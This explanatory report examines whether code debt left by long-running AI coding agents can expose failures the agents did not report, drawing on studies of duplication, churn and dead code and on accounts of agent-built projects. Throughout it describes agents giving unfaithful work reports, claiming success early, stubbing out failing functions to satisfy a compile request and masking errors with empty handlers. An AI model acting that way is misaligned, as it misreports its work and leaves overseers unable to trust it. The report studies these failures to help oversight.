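# Code debt as evidence of unreported failure in long-running AI coding agents

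## What code debt is and how a failed attempt could leave traces in it

Code debt is anything in source code that makes later changes slower or riskier, such as duplicated passages, unused functions, or routines so tangled that editing them breaks other code. Human programmers have always produced it, and coding agents produce it too. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code with little supervision. These agents now work on one codebase for hours or days before they report that they are done.

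Agents leave behind things like duplicate functions, dead code and half-finished replacements. These could be the remains of failed attempts that the agent never mentioned. If so, someone overseeing a long autonomous task could treat them as a warning, even without time to follow the work. But they can also have more innocent causes, and some failures leave no trace.

### How a coding agent works

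*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a task, which begins with a request in ordinary language. The software around the model sends it the request and a list of tools. The model responds with either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a message to the user. The software carries out each tool call, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The cycle ends when the model responds with a message instead, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

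That closing message often serves as the work report, the agent's own account of what it did and achieved. Nothing in the cycle ensures that the report is accurate. Codex returns control to the user when the model stops calling tools, whatever state the code is in. A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a long task grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. If an attempt failed in the first hour, the model may have only a condensed record of it when it writes the report.

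The trajectory is the full record of the agent's steps, including its messages, commands, edits and their results. The patch is the difference between the code before the agent started and the code it submitted. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each step, so the agent's report often becomes their main source on what changed. They call a report unfaithful when it contains a claim that the agent's own records contradict or do not support, whatever the agent's intent. In one of their cases, a user complained of missing database tables, and the agent added code to create them and announced that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every instruction it received, and the user met the same errors after a restart. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in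 37% of the 435 reports they checked.

Tests are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. An agent can run the visible tests and keep editing until they pass. Researchers keep other tests hidden and run them only on the finished work. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from work that agents had submitted as complete although it still failed the hidden tests. A request that ends this way is a silent miss.

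### Debt, duplication, churn and dead code

The debt metaphor comes from Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on building financial software. Shipping a first version is like borrowing money. It speeds up development if the debt is soon repaid with a rewrite, but otherwise "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt". According to *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems* (2021), many researchers now use a definition from Dagstuhl seminar 16162, held in 2016, which covers design or implementation choices that are expedient in the short term but can make a future change more costly or impossible. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management (TDM Guide for Practitioners)* (2026) concludes from this that debt is a problem only for someone who plans to change the code.

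Cunningham's metaphor and the later definition both concern the future effects of code, and neither requires that anything went wrong. Cunningham was writing about code that "may work fine and be completely acceptable to the customer". Treating debt as a record of past failure therefore needs its own evidence.

*Software Fairness Debt* (2024) separates code debt, such as duplication and needless complexity, from design debt, such as an overgrown class, though a tangled function could count as either. A small case of code debt, from an imaginary web shop:

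```python
if user.id == 4417: price *= 0.90   # discount for one customer
if user.id == 5020: price *= 0.85   # and for another
```

Both lines work. Every new discount will need a programmer to find this spot and edit it.

Duplication is code that repeats other code in the same project, exactly or in structure. Each copy is a clone:

```python
def net_price(p): return round(p / 1.21, 2)     # in cart.py
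def without_tax(x): return round(x / 1.21, 2)   # in invoice.py
```

If the code that applies a tax rate is duplicated, someone has to find both copies when the rate changes. Researchers also count Type-4 clones, which do the same job with different code.

Churn is code that someone rewrites or deletes soon after writing it:

```text
Monday:    timeout = 30
Thursday:  timeout = 300
```

Each study of churn chooses how soon a line must be changed to count. In *Coding on Copilot*, Harding and Kloster (2024) counted a line as churned if someone reverted or substantially revised it within two weeks of its author pushing it to the shared repository. They read churn as a sign that the change was incomplete or wrong when first pushed, which comes close to treating the metric as evidence of failure. But code can also churn because a customer changed their mind. The definition also leaves out rewrites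 made before the push, so an agent can rewrite a function forty times before pushing it without adding any churn.

Dead code is code that the program never runs or whose result it never uses. *DCE-LLM* (2025) distinguishes unused code from unreachable code, and two lines can show both:

```python
total = sum(prices)           # nothing reads total afterwards
if len(name) < 0: reject()    # a length is never negative
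```

Dead code, also called lava flow, causes problems even though it does nothing. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (2023) cites experiments in which it made programs harder to understand, and harder to maintain for developers who did not know the code. In one industrial web application, 48% of the changes developers made to dead methods were unnecessary, for instance because someone later removed the method.

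An abandoned implementation is a full or partial solution that its author replaced or gave up but left in the codebase:

```python
def send_mail_v2(msg): ...    # meant as the replacement; nothing calls it
def send_mail(msg): ...       # the original, still in use
```

Abandoned code is often dead code, but a program may still run an abandoned routine for a few old cases. Leftover code, the broadest of these terms, means anything in the final state that the task did not need, whatever its cause. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) looks for leftover code by undoing one block of a patch at a time and rerunning the task's tests. If the tests still pass, it counts the block as unneeded.

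### An invented example: the parser

Suppose a program reads its settings through a parser, code that turns text into data the program can use. The parser cannot handle nested sections, so a developer asks an agent to replace it with one that can, and to keep the existing tests passing.

The agent writes a 300-line file, `parser_v2.py`, and switches the program to it. Six of the 40 existing tests fail. After two hours of edits, three still fail, all on quoted text. The agent switches the program back to the old parser, reruns the tests and gets 40 passes. It reports, "I have replaced the settings parser and all tests pass." The tests do pass, but the program is still using the old parser, which would fail a hidden test with a nested section.

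An overseer who opens the final code finds two parsers, one of them unused. A dead-code tool would quickly flag the unused parser, but neither the overseer nor the tool can tell from the code why it is there. It might be a failed replacement, preparation for next week's work, or something the developer asked the agent to keep.

The version history helps only if the agent committed its work along the way. If it committed after each stage, the history shows a switch to the new parser and then a switch back, which suggests a failed attempt. If it committed only once, at the end, the two switches cancel out and the history contains a single entry that adds a file. Whoever takes over the work may not have the history at all. Li and colleagues rebuilt their unfinished repositories without the commit history and gave the next agent only the original request and the existing code.

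The trajectory records the failing test runs, the switch back and the report in order. Only it can show both that the replacement failed and that the agent had received the failing results before it reported the job done. Reading a trajectory this way still takes some work. Goel and colleagues had to replay the edits in sequence to find which step wrote each line, because the trajectories they studied record every tool call but not the state of the repository between calls.

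*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) uses the term agentic entropy for the process by which an agent's successive updates drift away from a system's intended design. It calls the result agentic technical debt, meaning the misaligned structure and duplicated logic that the drift leaves in the code. The paper also describes cognitive debt, which affects human reviewers. When changes come faster than reviewers can understand them, they lose their mental picture of the system and catch less of the later drift.

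The paper's scenario concerns a web application in which all database access must go through one dedicated layer. An agent adds a cache to speed up the product catalogue and queries the database directly to reduce latency. The tests pass, the pages load faster, and the patch looks harmless. Only the agent's plan shows explicitly that it broke the rule. The paper argues from this scenario and does not measure how often this happens, but the scenario is a problem for the idea that debt indicates failure, because the agent did what the user asked, with nothing left over, and still made the codebase worse.

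### How a failure could leave a trace

The parser is an example of an abandoned replacement. A migration, in which someone moves a system's rules into new code, can fail less visibly. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a case in which an agent carried over the rules that were explicit in the old code but missed some that were buried in optional parameters and start-up settings, including one that stopped users from deleting certain codes. The new code may contain no sign of such a gap, which becomes visible when someone compares the two systems. If the old system stays in service to cover the missing rules, the project has two overlapping versions.

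A stub, which is a named function whose working code has been left for later, is easier to spot. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) identifies stubs by an empty body, an explicit "not implemented" error, or a bare return value next to a "TODO" comment. Always returning the same value is not enough to make a function a stub, because the developer may have intended it.

A fallback, which is code that takes over when something goes wrong, is harder to see if it also hides the failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes one in a live system that runs language-model agents. An automated tool inserted a new line into eight scripts but left out the import that the line needed. The line crashed in all eight, but a guard written to continue after errors caught each crash and skipped the new validation step, "while every test and syntax check passed".

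In the same system, new code went unused because nobody connected it. The system ran a set of automatic checks, but 67 of them kept their code in a field with a different name from the one the system read. For months, it executed an empty piece of text in place of each of these checks and recorded a pass. Someone discovered the fault by deliberately breaking a new check to make sure it could fail, and finding that it still passed. Human programmers can make both mistakes. An agent that treats passing tests as its signal to stop has little reason to look further.

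### The same traces without a failure

Duplication is one form of code debt. An agent that never looks for an existing function will write another one, which may work perfectly. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents series of five requests on the same repository. They distinguished existing code that the agent never opened from code that it read but did not call. By the fifth request, 50.8% of the series contained a rewritten version of code the project already had, while the share of tests passed barely changed.

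Old code can also stay because nobody asked the agent to remove it. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took code that developers had deleted from open-source Python projects and put it back into newer versions, where it broke working tests. On a 40-task subset, it compared an explicit instruction to clean up obsolete code with a general request to repair the program. With only the general request, the share of obsolete lines that three models deleted was 28 to 37 percentage points lower, though their scores for repairing the tests changed comparatively little. Caution about deleting or failure to recognise the code as obsolete could explain this, but in both cases the leftover code was there before the agent started.

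Some of that old code was once needed. One example in *RepoClean* is a helper function that let Jedi, a Python library, run on Python 2. Jedi's developers deleted the function when they dropped support for that version. Such compatibility code looks much like an abandoned implementation to anyone who does not know which versions the project still supports.

Temporary files and needless fallbacks may also reflect only a model's habits. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, noted in its prompting advice for Claude 4 that the models sometimes create temporary files as a scratchpad, and suggested telling them to clean up at the end. Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, for the later Opus 4.5, tells the model not to add fallbacks for situations that cannot arise, or compatibility layers where it could just change the code. A company has little reason to write such instructions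 unless the model does these things unprompted. *The Order Is the Guarantee* (2026) argues more broadly that in loosely supervised "vibe coding", each prompt adds a local solution and keeps the earlier scaffolding, so redundancy grows even when every prompt succeeds.

### Failures that leave nothing behind

If the agent in the parser example had deleted `parser_v2.py` before reporting, the final code would have been clean, but the report would still have been false. Deleting files is an ordinary part of an agent's work. Goel and colleagues illustrate their method with a date function that raises an error on empty input. Their imagined agent writes a script to reproduce the error, adds a type check and a debugging line while it investigates, then writes the fix and renames a variable. It deletes the script at the end, so the patch contains the type check, the debugging line and the new name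 as leftovers, but no sign of the script.

An agent can also fail without changing its plan. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a task in Astropy, an astronomy library, that required a four-line change to remove an unwanted data conversion. Claude thought the task was to keep the conversion and add a warning. It submitted a patch in all five runs, and all five were wrong. In a case like this there may be no rejected draft, because the agent followed the wrong plan from start to finish.

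A trace is stronger evidence of a hidden failure when it rarely appears without one. In a hypothetical set of 100 agent runs, 10 conceal a failed attempt, and 5 of those leave duplicate code behind. Another 18 runs contain duplicates only because the agent did not look for existing code. An overseer would then see 23 runs with duplicates, of which 5 conceal a failure. Finding a duplicate raises the probability of a concealed failure from 10% to about 22%, which makes it useful evidence. But flagging every run with a duplicate would also produce 18 false alarms and miss half of the concealed failures.

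### Four claims to test

The idea that code debt exposes unreported failure contains four separate claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

1. Debt builds up in agents' code. Testing this takes measurements of the same codebase over time, and a comparison with human developers, who also leave duplicates and dead code.

2. Leftover code comes from failed attempts. The final code cannot settle this, as the two parsers show. Someone has to trace each leftover to the step that wrote it and find out what the agent was doing there.

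3. Those failures went unreported. Here the test is to compare the work report with the trajectory. It has to allow for failures the agent never noticed. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a feature in stages, they left earlier errors unnoticed in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. An agent that missed its own error is in a different position from the one in the parser example, which had the failing tests in front of it.

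4. A maintainability metric, a number computed from code or its history to show how hard the code will be to change, tells an overseer something that other checks do not. What such metrics measure is itself in dispute. Even a sound one would have to add to what the overseer could learn by running better tests, or by having a second model compare the report with the trajectory. Its best chance is probably where the trajectory is missing or too long for anyone to read.

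## Duplication, churn and surviving defects in real repositories

*AIDev* (2026), a dataset of coding agents' work on the code-hosting site GitHub, lists 932,791 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject) in 116,211 repositories. Records like these let researchers test whether debt builds up in agents' code. Some studies count the problems that individual AI-written changes add, and others compare whole projects before and after they adopt an AI tool.

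### What AI-written commits add and remove

For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits (saved changes to a repository) from 6,299 repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars each. Each commit's record names an AI tool as the account that made the change, in the author's name or email address, or in a "Co-authored-by" line in the commit message. The tools are GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. The team checked 100 of the commits by hand and confirmed the attribution of 99. The repository for the other commit was no longer available.

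They then ran static analysis, which searches code for known problem patterns without running it, on each changed file before and after the commit. They counted an issue as introduced if it appeared only in the later version and on a line the commit had changed. The commits introduced 484,366 issues. Code smells, which make code harder to maintain but may never break it, made up 89.3% of them. Another 6.0% were correctness errors and 4.7% were security problems. All the issues came from 9.1% of the commits, an average of about 17 each, and the tools detected none in the rest.

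Much of this is minor. Unused variables, arguments and imports make up about 14% of the total and are the closest thing in the data to dead code. But the tools mostly check for unused code within a single file. They would probably miss `parser_v2.py` from the invented example, because another file could in principle import its functions. The study therefore measures minor untidiness much better than it measures abandoned implementations.

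The most common single smell was broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases. An exception is the signal a program raises when something goes wrong, and a broad handler catches every such signal regardless of cause. Claude Code added one to ArchiveBox, a web-archiving program:

```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

If the file was missing or damaged, the program continued without the data and showed no error. A commit fixed this within hours.

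Among the 28,931 correctness errors, 82% were references to a name that did not exist. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant but never defined the constant. The script crashed, and a maintainer added the definition three weeks later. In Firecrawl, a web-scraping tool, Devin passed a variable called `cache` that the function did not have, and the maintainers took 42 days to fix it. These cases look more like unreported failure than an unused import does, because the agent handed over code that could not work. But running the faulty line once would have exposed the mistake, so the agent probably never ran it. If so, it had no failed attempt to report.

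Liu and colleagues also looked for each issue in the latest version of its repository. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 22.7% were still there.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The oldest group of issues has about as many survivors as the newest, though it should have the fewest if developers kept clearing up old issues at a steady rate. Perhaps developers remove most issues within weeks and rarely return to the rest, but the groups may also differ in their mix of tools and projects. The survival figures are approximate. In a hand-checked sample of 99 issues, about 14% were not real problems, and the pipeline had mislabeled the survival of about 15%. An issue also counted as resolved if someone had deleted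 the file containing it.

The same commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced, so the large number of new smells does not mean that the codebases ended up with more smells overall. The rule for counting fixes was looser, though, because it included any issue that disappeared from a changed file, wherever in the file it had been. For security, however, the commits introduced about 1.5 issues for each one they fixed.

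The study also doesn't compare AI-written commits with human ones. Liu and colleagues explain that commits without an AI label may still contain AI-written code, which makes a clean human sample hard to assemble. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) propose a way around this in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, a registered report, which sets out a study's methods before the researchers carry it out. They plan to take issues that developers of established open-source projects resolved before 2021, restore the code to its state before each fix, and have agents write their own fixes. They would then use static analysis to compare the human and agent fixes for the same issue. The 2021 cut-off keeps AI-written code out of the human sample, but it also makes it likely that the models saw some of the human fixes in training, which could make their code look more human than it would on new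 work.

### Copying, reuse and hidden errors since 2023

GitClear, a company that sells code analytics, has published the most widely quoted figures on duplication. Its latest study, with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives these results:

| Measure | What it counts | Change |
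|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Runs of five or more repeated lines | +81% |
| Moved code | Existing code that a commit relocates | −70% |
| Legacy refactoring | Changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year | −74% |
| Functional connectivity | Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
| Error masking | Code that suppresses errors without examining their cause | +47% |

Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. According to GitKraken's *The AI Productivity Paradox and How We're Solving It*, they built a product together that tracks technical debt and the effects of AI. The companies chose the measures and benefit when customers worry about code quality, though this does not make the figures wrong.

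Accounts of the study can give different figures for the fall in code reuse because more than one of these measures can be taken for reuse. The 70% is the fall in moved code. GitClear treats moved code as a sign of reuse because, according to an earlier LeadDev article, programmers typically move code to turn it into a module that several parts of the program can share. The 35% is the fall in calls to other functions, a more direct measure because it is closer to what most programmers mean by reusing code. The 74% is about maintaining old code, not reuse.

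The share of moved code can also fall because programmers add more new code. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* puts moved code at 25% of changes in 2021 and under 10% in 2025. A team that changes 100 lines a day might move 25 of them. If it starts using AI and writes 150 extra new lines a day, the moved share drops to 10% even though the team still moves 25 lines. The lower share would still mean that the codebase was growing faster than programmers consolidated it, but not that they had stopped consolidating.

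The decline in legacy refactoring matters more for abandoned implementations, which stay until someone goes back to the old code. It fits the *RepoClean* experiments, in which models deleted much less obsolete code when they weren't told to. But developers may also leave old code alone because it works or because they are busy with new features.

Error masking is the measure closest to hidden failure. GitClear counts blocks that catch errors, operators that return nothing when an object is missing, and stubbed methods. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev that AI "strongly prefers to write code that won't be labeled as a defect". The 47% rise in error masking is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding, in a different sample, that broad exception handling was the most common smell. Good programs also have to handle errors, however, and the density of such code does not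 show whether a given instance is a sensible precaution or hides a failure. Harding similarly says that maintainers will eventually have to work out which error handling someone added for a reason.

Only a quarter of the commits in the study were AI-assisted. The trends cover all commits, so they also reflect any other changes in software development after 2023.

### Churn relative to output

Churn seems more closely related to failure than duplication does, and it has grown too. DesignRush's *AI-Assisted Development Is Creating a New Kind of Technical Debt*, summarising an earlier GitClear report, shows churn rising from 3.1% in 2020 to 5.7% in 2024. But developers who write more code also tend to rewrite more, so raw churn counts make productive developers look careless.

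GitClear's data on individual developers allows a correction for this. Harding (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, analysed 2,172 developer-weeks from commercial teams between September and December 2025. A developer-week is one developer's work in one week. Usage data from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code placed each one in a group, from non-users to power users. To measure output, Harding used Diff Delta, GitClear's own score for how much durable, substantive change a developer makes. Dividing churn by that score gives the last two rows:

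| Weekly average | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Diff Delta | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Churned lines per 1,000 Diff Delta | 41 | 93 | 56 |
| Relative to non-users | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

GitClear's headline is that heavy AI users produced 9 times the churn and 4 to 10 times the durable code of non-users. These figures mix two groups. The 9 is for regular users, while the upper end of the output range is for power users, whose churn was about 19 times that of non-users. Dividing 9 by 10 would therefore wrongly suggest that the heaviest users churned slightly less than non-users for the same output. When churn and output come from the same group, the ratio is about 2.3 for regular users and 1.4 for power users. Harding gets 2.2 for regular users with a broader average of output measures, and warns that the power-user group is too small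 for statistical significance.

So most of the ninefold difference comes from the amount of work, and regular users have roughly double the churn of non-users per unit of output. That comparison is still between different people. Harding argues that heavy users are more often senior engineers or work at startups, and that developers may use AI most in weeks when they are already productive. When he compared regular users with themselves a year earlier, their output had risen by about 25%, far less than the fourfold gap between them and non-users. Some of the extra churn may also reflect who uses AI. Harding mentions indecision about a product's direction as one cause of churn, and a startup could have plenty of that indecision without any of its code having failed.

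A warning rule that flagged every developer with more than 50 churned lines a week would flag both the average regular user and the average power user. But the average power user's churn, adjusted for output, is closer to a non-user's than to a regular user's.

### Projects before and after they adopt AI tools

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, tried to separate the effect of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, from differences between the projects that adopt it and those that don't. Developers can give Cursor standing instructions in a configuration file, and the first commit of such a file shows roughly when a project adopted the tool. The researchers matched 806 projects that had these files with 1,380 similar projects that didn't, by main programming language and activity over the preceding months.

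Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. Suppose an adopting project goes from 100 warnings to 150, while a similar project without Cursor goes from 100 to 120. The adopter's increase of 50, minus the other project's increase of 20, leaves 30 extra warnings as the estimated effect. With hundreds of projects that adopt in different months, the calculation has two steps. He and colleagues first fitted a model using only the months in which a project had not adopted Cursor. They then used it to predict what each adopter would have looked like without the tool:

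```text
expected value = the project's usual level
               + the change common to all projects that month
               + adjustments for size, age and activity

effect of Cursor = average of (actual value - expected value)
                   over all months after adoption
```

The estimate depends on the assumption that adopters would otherwise have developed like the comparison projects. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups should at least have followed similar trends before adoption. He et al. tested this for the months before adoption and found no significant difference in any of their measures.

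Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same method to projects in the AIDev dataset with at least ten pull requests by autonomous agents such as Codex, Devin or Claude Code. They counted the first of these requests as adoption and split the projects by previous use of AI. They found no trace of an AI-assisted editor in 401 "agent-first" projects, while 117 "IDE-first" projects had used one before their first agent pull request. An IDE is the editor and set of tools in which a programmer works.

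| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, agent-first | Agents, IDE-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | −6% (n.s.) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (n.s.) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (n.s.) | +8% (n.s.) | −1% (n.s.) |

"N.s." means the change was not statistically significant. Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow, and it rises with branches and loops, especially nested ones. Complexity increased in all three groups. Among Cursor adopters the increase persisted, but the gain in speed lasted only for the first two months.

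Codebase growth explains at least part of the increase in warnings. The Cursor figures for warnings and complexity are totals for a whole codebase, and a bigger codebase usually has more of both. In a second model, which followed how each month's figures depended on earlier ones, He and colleagues found that growth accounted for most of the increase in these totals. Apart from that growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but it still raised complexity by about 9%. The same model linked higher complexity and more warnings to fewer new lines later on, which supports treating these metrics as debt.

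Complexity rose in the IDE-first projects even though the number of added lines did not increase, so more code cannot explain the rise. But complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, and the agents could not have caused that early difference. Agarwal and colleagues call such differences concerning but do not think they are widespread enough to invalidate the comparison. The IDE-first group also had only 73 comparison projects, so the agent-first result deserves more weight.

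The extra complexity could come from the same habit that masks errors, which is adding handlers and fallbacks. Each one adds a branch, so an agent that adds many would raise the complexity score. Neither paper tested this, and ordinary new features also add branches.

### Why the duplication figures disagree

GitClear found an 81% increase in duplication, while the two adoption studies found no significant increase. Their results do not rule out a much smaller increase, because the standard errors imply a 95% range of about −2% to +17% for Cursor and −1% to +18% for the agent-first projects. He and colleagues also saw signs of a modest increase among the heaviest Cursor users.

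Much of the gap may come from measuring different things. GitClear measures changes, whereas the adoption studies measure the share of duplicated lines in the whole codebase, most of which is usually old. A sharp rise in new duplication can therefore change the overall share only slightly. For example, a project might have 100,000 lines, of which 5,000 are duplicates, and add 10,000 more. If the duplication rate in the new code is 81% higher than before, the new code contains 905 duplicates instead of 500. The project then has 5,905 duplicates in 110,000 lines, so its duplicated share has risen from 5.0% to 5.4%, an increase of only about 7%. The increase would be larger in a project that grew faster.

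GitClear also uses a lower threshold for duplication, five repeated lines. The adoption studies used SonarQube, a static-analysis program that usually requires at least ten repeated statements or 100 repeated tokens (units of code such as names and symbols). An agent that copies a six-line helper into several files would raise GitClear's figure but not SonarQube's.

GitClear's figures are hard to reconcile. The earlier LeadDev article reports an eightfold increase during 2024 in blocks of five or more lines that duplicate adjacent code. The later study reports an 81% increase over a longer period. Perhaps GitClear stopped requiring the copies to be adjacent, or changed the sample. Among individual developers, regular AI users produced 4.1 times as many copied lines as non-users, but also 4.2 times as much output, so they duplicated no more for the same amount of work. Harding thinks that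 experienced developers, who were the heaviest AI users in late 2025, caught many of the copies. He predicts that duplication will increase as less experienced developers use AI more.

All these measures detect repeated text, so they miss cases where an agent solves the same problem again with different code, which Ma and colleagues found in about half of their series of requests. They are also likely to miss a failed replacement such as `parser_v2.py`, which may share few lines with the old parser. A low duplication score is therefore weak evidence that a project has no abandoned implementations.

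### What happened before the commit

As in the parser example, a commit usually has no record of the attempts behind it. The ArchiveBox commit would be the same whether Claude added the empty handler after seeing the file fail to load or wrote it out of habit on the first attempt.

Pull requests also include a description, which AIDev records. When an agent writes the description, it serves as a kind of work report. A researcher could compare it with the submitted code and might find a claim that the code contradicts. But checking a statement such as "I ran all the tests" requires the agent's trajectory, which a pull request does not normally include.

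It is also often unclear how much of the work the AI did alone. Liu and colleagues group every variant of a product under one name. A "Co-authored-by" line looks the same whether a developer directed each edit or left the agent to work overnight. A Cursor configuration file shows that somebody set the tool up, but not how they used it. Most of the Cursor projects adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025, but Cursor didn't make agent mode the default until February 2025. Of the 806 projects, 345 also showed signs of possible use of Copilot, which began as an autocomplete tool.

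Agarwal and colleagues come closest to isolating autonomous agents because they start from pull requests that agents wrote, but their outcomes cover the whole repository, including everything people committed in the same months. These studies also don't select for long-horizon tasks. They count a commit that took an agent ten hours the same as one that took a minute, although the longer task left far more room for failed attempts.

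## Accounts of large programs built mostly by agents

In 2026, several people who had run agents on large projects published accounts of the work, with details that a commit history leaves out.

In January 2026, Cursor published the first account, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which describes a swarm of agents that spent a week building a web browser called FastRender. Willison later interviewed Lin about the project in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) covers an internal product at OpenAI that Codex wrote in full. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to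 Rust. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) reports on swarms that rebuilt the database SQLite from its manual.

| Program | Size | Duration | What people did | Main check on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Over 1 million lines | About a week | Wrote the instructions, then could only stop the run | The Rust compiler, web standards, screenshots |
| C compiler | 100,000 lines | Two weeks | One researcher built the tests and the agents' working environment | Test suites, comparison with the established compiler GCC |
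| OpenAI product | About 1 million lines | Five months | Three engineers, later seven, wrote prompts but no code | Tests and reviews by agents, daily users |
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig, ported to Rust | 11 days | One engineer monitored the agents and corrected their instructions | Bun's existing tests |
| SQLite | 4,645 and 9,908 lines in two of the newer swarm's runs | Graded at four hours, finished later | Supplied the manual and reviewed each finished run | Tests the agents never saw |

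All the authors work for companies that sell coding agents. Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that much of the port used an unreleased Anthropic model. The companies also choose which projects to write up, and they are less likely to publish a post about a swarm that produced nothing. These accounts can show that agents sometimes write the same component twice, but not how often this happens in other projects. The admissions are probably the most reliable part, because the authors had little reason to invent them.

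Outsiders have confirmed some of the successes. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who compared Carlini's compiler to a "competent textbook implementation". Willison (2026) also found a version number in an installed copy of Claude Code that is consistent with Sumner's statement that Claude Code already runs on the Rust version of Bun.

### Where the duplicates and stubs came from

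Carlini reports that code written by language models frequently re-implements functions a project already has, which fits what Ma and colleagues found in their experiments. In a swarm, poor coordination adds to this duplication. Cursor's swarms have planner agents, which divide up the goal, and worker agents, which write the code. Lin found that two planners with no information about each other sometimes had the same thing built in different parts of the codebase.

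Cursor gave its old swarm and a redesigned one the same SQLite task, with the same models and time budget. With Grok 4.5, the old swarm spread its work over 54 packages, including three separate ones for SQL, while the new swarm settled on nine. The old run made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new run's pace, and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts. The new run had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Cursor paused the old run because the conflicts were accelerating.

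In that run, sprawling code and heavy rewriting did go with failure. The finished programs from two other model combinations are less tidy evidence:

| Planner model and swarm | Lines of engine code | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, old swarm | 64,305 | 100% |
| Fable 5, new swarm | 9,908 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8, old swarm | 19,013 | 97% |
| Opus 4.8, new swarm | 4,645 | 100% |

The old Fable run produced by far the most code and passed every test. The old Opus run produced less than a third as much and failed 3% of the tests. An overseer who assumed the largest program was the broken one would have been wrong. This is only an illustration, since there were just four programs and Lin gives total lines rather than duplicated ones.

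The browser contains a duplicate much like the two parsers in the invented example. Some agents were writing a JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs the code in web pages. Another agent needed a working engine sooner, so it added an existing one, QuickJS. Lin recalled in the interview with Willison that the agent left a note explaining that it was unblocking itself and that someone should remove QuickJS once the other engine was ready. An overseer who saw only the final code might take either engine for an abandoned implementation.

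The stubs in Bun are closer to concealed failure. Sumner asked the agents to get every package to compile, and they began replacing functions that failed to compile with stubs, empty stand-ins that met the literal request. They also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner, who spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents' output, told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Both habits stopped within hours. The comments were a useful warning, though a metric that counts duplicates or unused functions would not detect them.

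Some of these projects also kept direct records of what had gone wrong. When Carlini's agents got stuck on a bug, they often kept a document of failed approaches. At OpenAI, Codex works from plans that include progress and decision logs, and the team stores these plans in the repository with a list of known technical debt. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that each worker in the browser swarm ended its task with a note to its planner that included concerns and deviations from the plan. If such records are accurate, an overseer could read them instead of guessing what went wrong from dead code.

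In early attempts at Cursor's browser, Lin saw a single agent frequently stop and declare success when it was far from finished. The lead agent in a later version of the swarm also claimed to be done too early. Cursor was logging every agent message, command and result at that stage, so the team could compare such claims with the logs without inferring anything from the code.

### Cleanup as a standing job

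Lopopolo's team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". Codex copied patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones, so flaws spread. When weekly cleanup was no longer enough, the team wrote its preferences down as rules, such as using a shared package instead of writing a new helper function. Recurring Codex tasks now search for violations and propose fixes, most of which people can review in under a minute.

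The other teams also gave cleanup to agents. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and another to criticise the compiler's design and restructure it. Sumner ran several rounds of cleanup before merging the port, including one to remove duplication. In Cursor's newer swarm, workers can flag a file that has grown too large, and the system then blocks further changes to it until another agent has split it up. Cursor assigned less cleanup in the browser swarm. It had originally put one agent in charge of quality control and merging, but removed the role because hundreds of workers were waiting for that agent.

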